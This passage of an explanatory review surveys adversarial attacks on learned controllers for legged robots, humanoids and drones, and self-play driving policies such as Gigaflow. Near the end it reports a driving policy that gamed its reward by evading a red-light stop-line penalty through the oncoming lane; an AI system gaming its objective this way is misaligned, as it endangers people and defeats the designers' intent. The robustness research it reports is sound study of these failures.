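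The evidence that the competition controller's repair worked is a small number of failed searches for weaknesses, and each search tends to settle on a single strategy. The adversary also never altered the controller's 208 measurements of ground height. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these are probably vulnerable too, and that their method might miss some weaknesses. Similar repairs haven't always worked as well. *ASGARD* (2026), a paper on protecting drones, cites an earlier attack on a controller's actions that further training only partly prevented.

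### Errors in what a robot sees

A four-legged robot relies on vision most on stairs. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, warns that misjudging depth by about a centimeter while climbing can make the robot misplace a foot and start to fall within half a second. By contrast, a car that briefly misjudges its surroundings usually brakes. The survey also says that researchers had tested existing defenses against false camera and laser signals only on cars.

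*PROOF* (2026) tested a legged robot with a fallback for unfamiliar visual input. An operator covered its view, shone a flashlight at it or waved a mirror, and the researchers also blurred, blanked out or added noise to the depth images. The robot succeeded in all five trials of every test on flat ground. On stairs, blurring was the most harmful, and the robot succeeded in two of five trials with blurred images at 1 m/s. It never failed when the depth image was blank, perhaps because a missing image is easier to recognize as unreliable than a slightly wrong one. Nobody had optimized these disturbances to cause a fall, so the results don't show how the robot would do against a trained adversary.

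### Humanoids and drones

Researchers demonstrated the ANYmal attack on their own robot. The attacks on humanoids and drones described next were also demonstrations, done only in simulation.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, attacked controllers for the Unitree G1 humanoid by altering the controllers' observations and actions. Training penalizes the adversary for every step on which it interferes, so it learns to wait for vulnerable moments, such as the robot's first step onto a staircase. The table compares its attacks with random disturbances of the same maximum size.

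| How the controller trained | Success under random disturbances | Success under the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 94.4% | 0% |
| Against the learned attack | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Domain randomization gave no protection against the learned attack, though it looked effective against random disturbances. The 95.7% figure may be optimistic, because Zhang, Cao and colleagues don't say whether the adversary in this test had trained against the finished controller.

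The tests on the real robot used ordinary terrain instead of attacks, with 20 attempts on each kind. The controller trained against the adversary climbed stairs in 85% of attempts and slopes in 90%, compared with 45% and 55% for the one trained with domain randomization. It also completed a 48-second dance, while the other controller lost its balance after 26 seconds. Practice against an adversary can therefore help a robot even if nobody attacks it. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports a similar benefit for a two-legged robot. Adversarial training raised its success rate from 12% to 73% under the largest random changes to its speed commands.

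*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) trained an adversary to choose when to jam the signals of a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The adversary brought the drone down every time, even with noisy information about the drone's position. By the paper's measure, failure took 0.47 to 0.68 seconds, compared with 0.92 seconds for jamming at regular intervals. Losing signals endangers any drone, so this result isn't evidence of a flaw particular to self-trained policies.

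Tests on real drones have used more ordinary disturbances. In *RAPTOR* (2025), a single learned policy kept several quadrotors flying after researchers hit them with a tool, rested the tool on top of them and blew air at them with a strong fan. These results are encouraging, but the simpler ANYmal controller had also passed every standard push test.

### Self-play on the road

Self-play has also produced policies that drive well in simulation. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained one at Apple in the Gigaflow simulator, without examples of human driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). The policy drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on eight graphics processors.

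One network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in each simulated world, up to 150 in total. Each gets its own randomly chosen reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. No driver can see another's weights, so the policy has to cope with unpredictable behavior even though it is playing against itself.

The policy beat the best specialized programs on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In one benchmark based on recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In a long-running test, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. This is weaker evidence of robustness, because all the other drivers were running the same policy with settings that put safety first. The benchmarks used other kinds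 of traffic, but those drivers weren't searching for the policy's weaknesses.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues caution that all their work took place in simulation and that the policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of inferring them from camera images. Their work therefore doesn't show that a self-trained policy can drive safely on real roads.

The variety of drivers in training seems to matter a great deal. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by self-play without varying the rewards. One policy almost never caused a collision among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times higher among cars that followed a standard set of traffic rules. The gap remained after 100 billion training steps. They credit Gigaflow's varied rewards with narrowing the gap.

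Training on a greater variety of roads also helps. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on ten maps caused a collision in 42.8% of tests with rule-based traffic, compared with 3.2% for policies trained on 10,000 maps. Using 50,000 maps brought no further improvement. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving to the training cut the collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%.

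In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build on Gigaflow's approach for real roads in Tartu, Estonia. Their policies were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored around 30 out of 100 on a benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93. The researchers consider their policies not yet safe enough for real traffic. One policy learned to avoid the penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

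The policies also relied too much on other drivers to cooperate. When one tried to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming one, both sometimes braked and stayed where they were. Another driver could probably exploit this by refusing to move, although Sisask and colleagues didn't train an adversary to try it.
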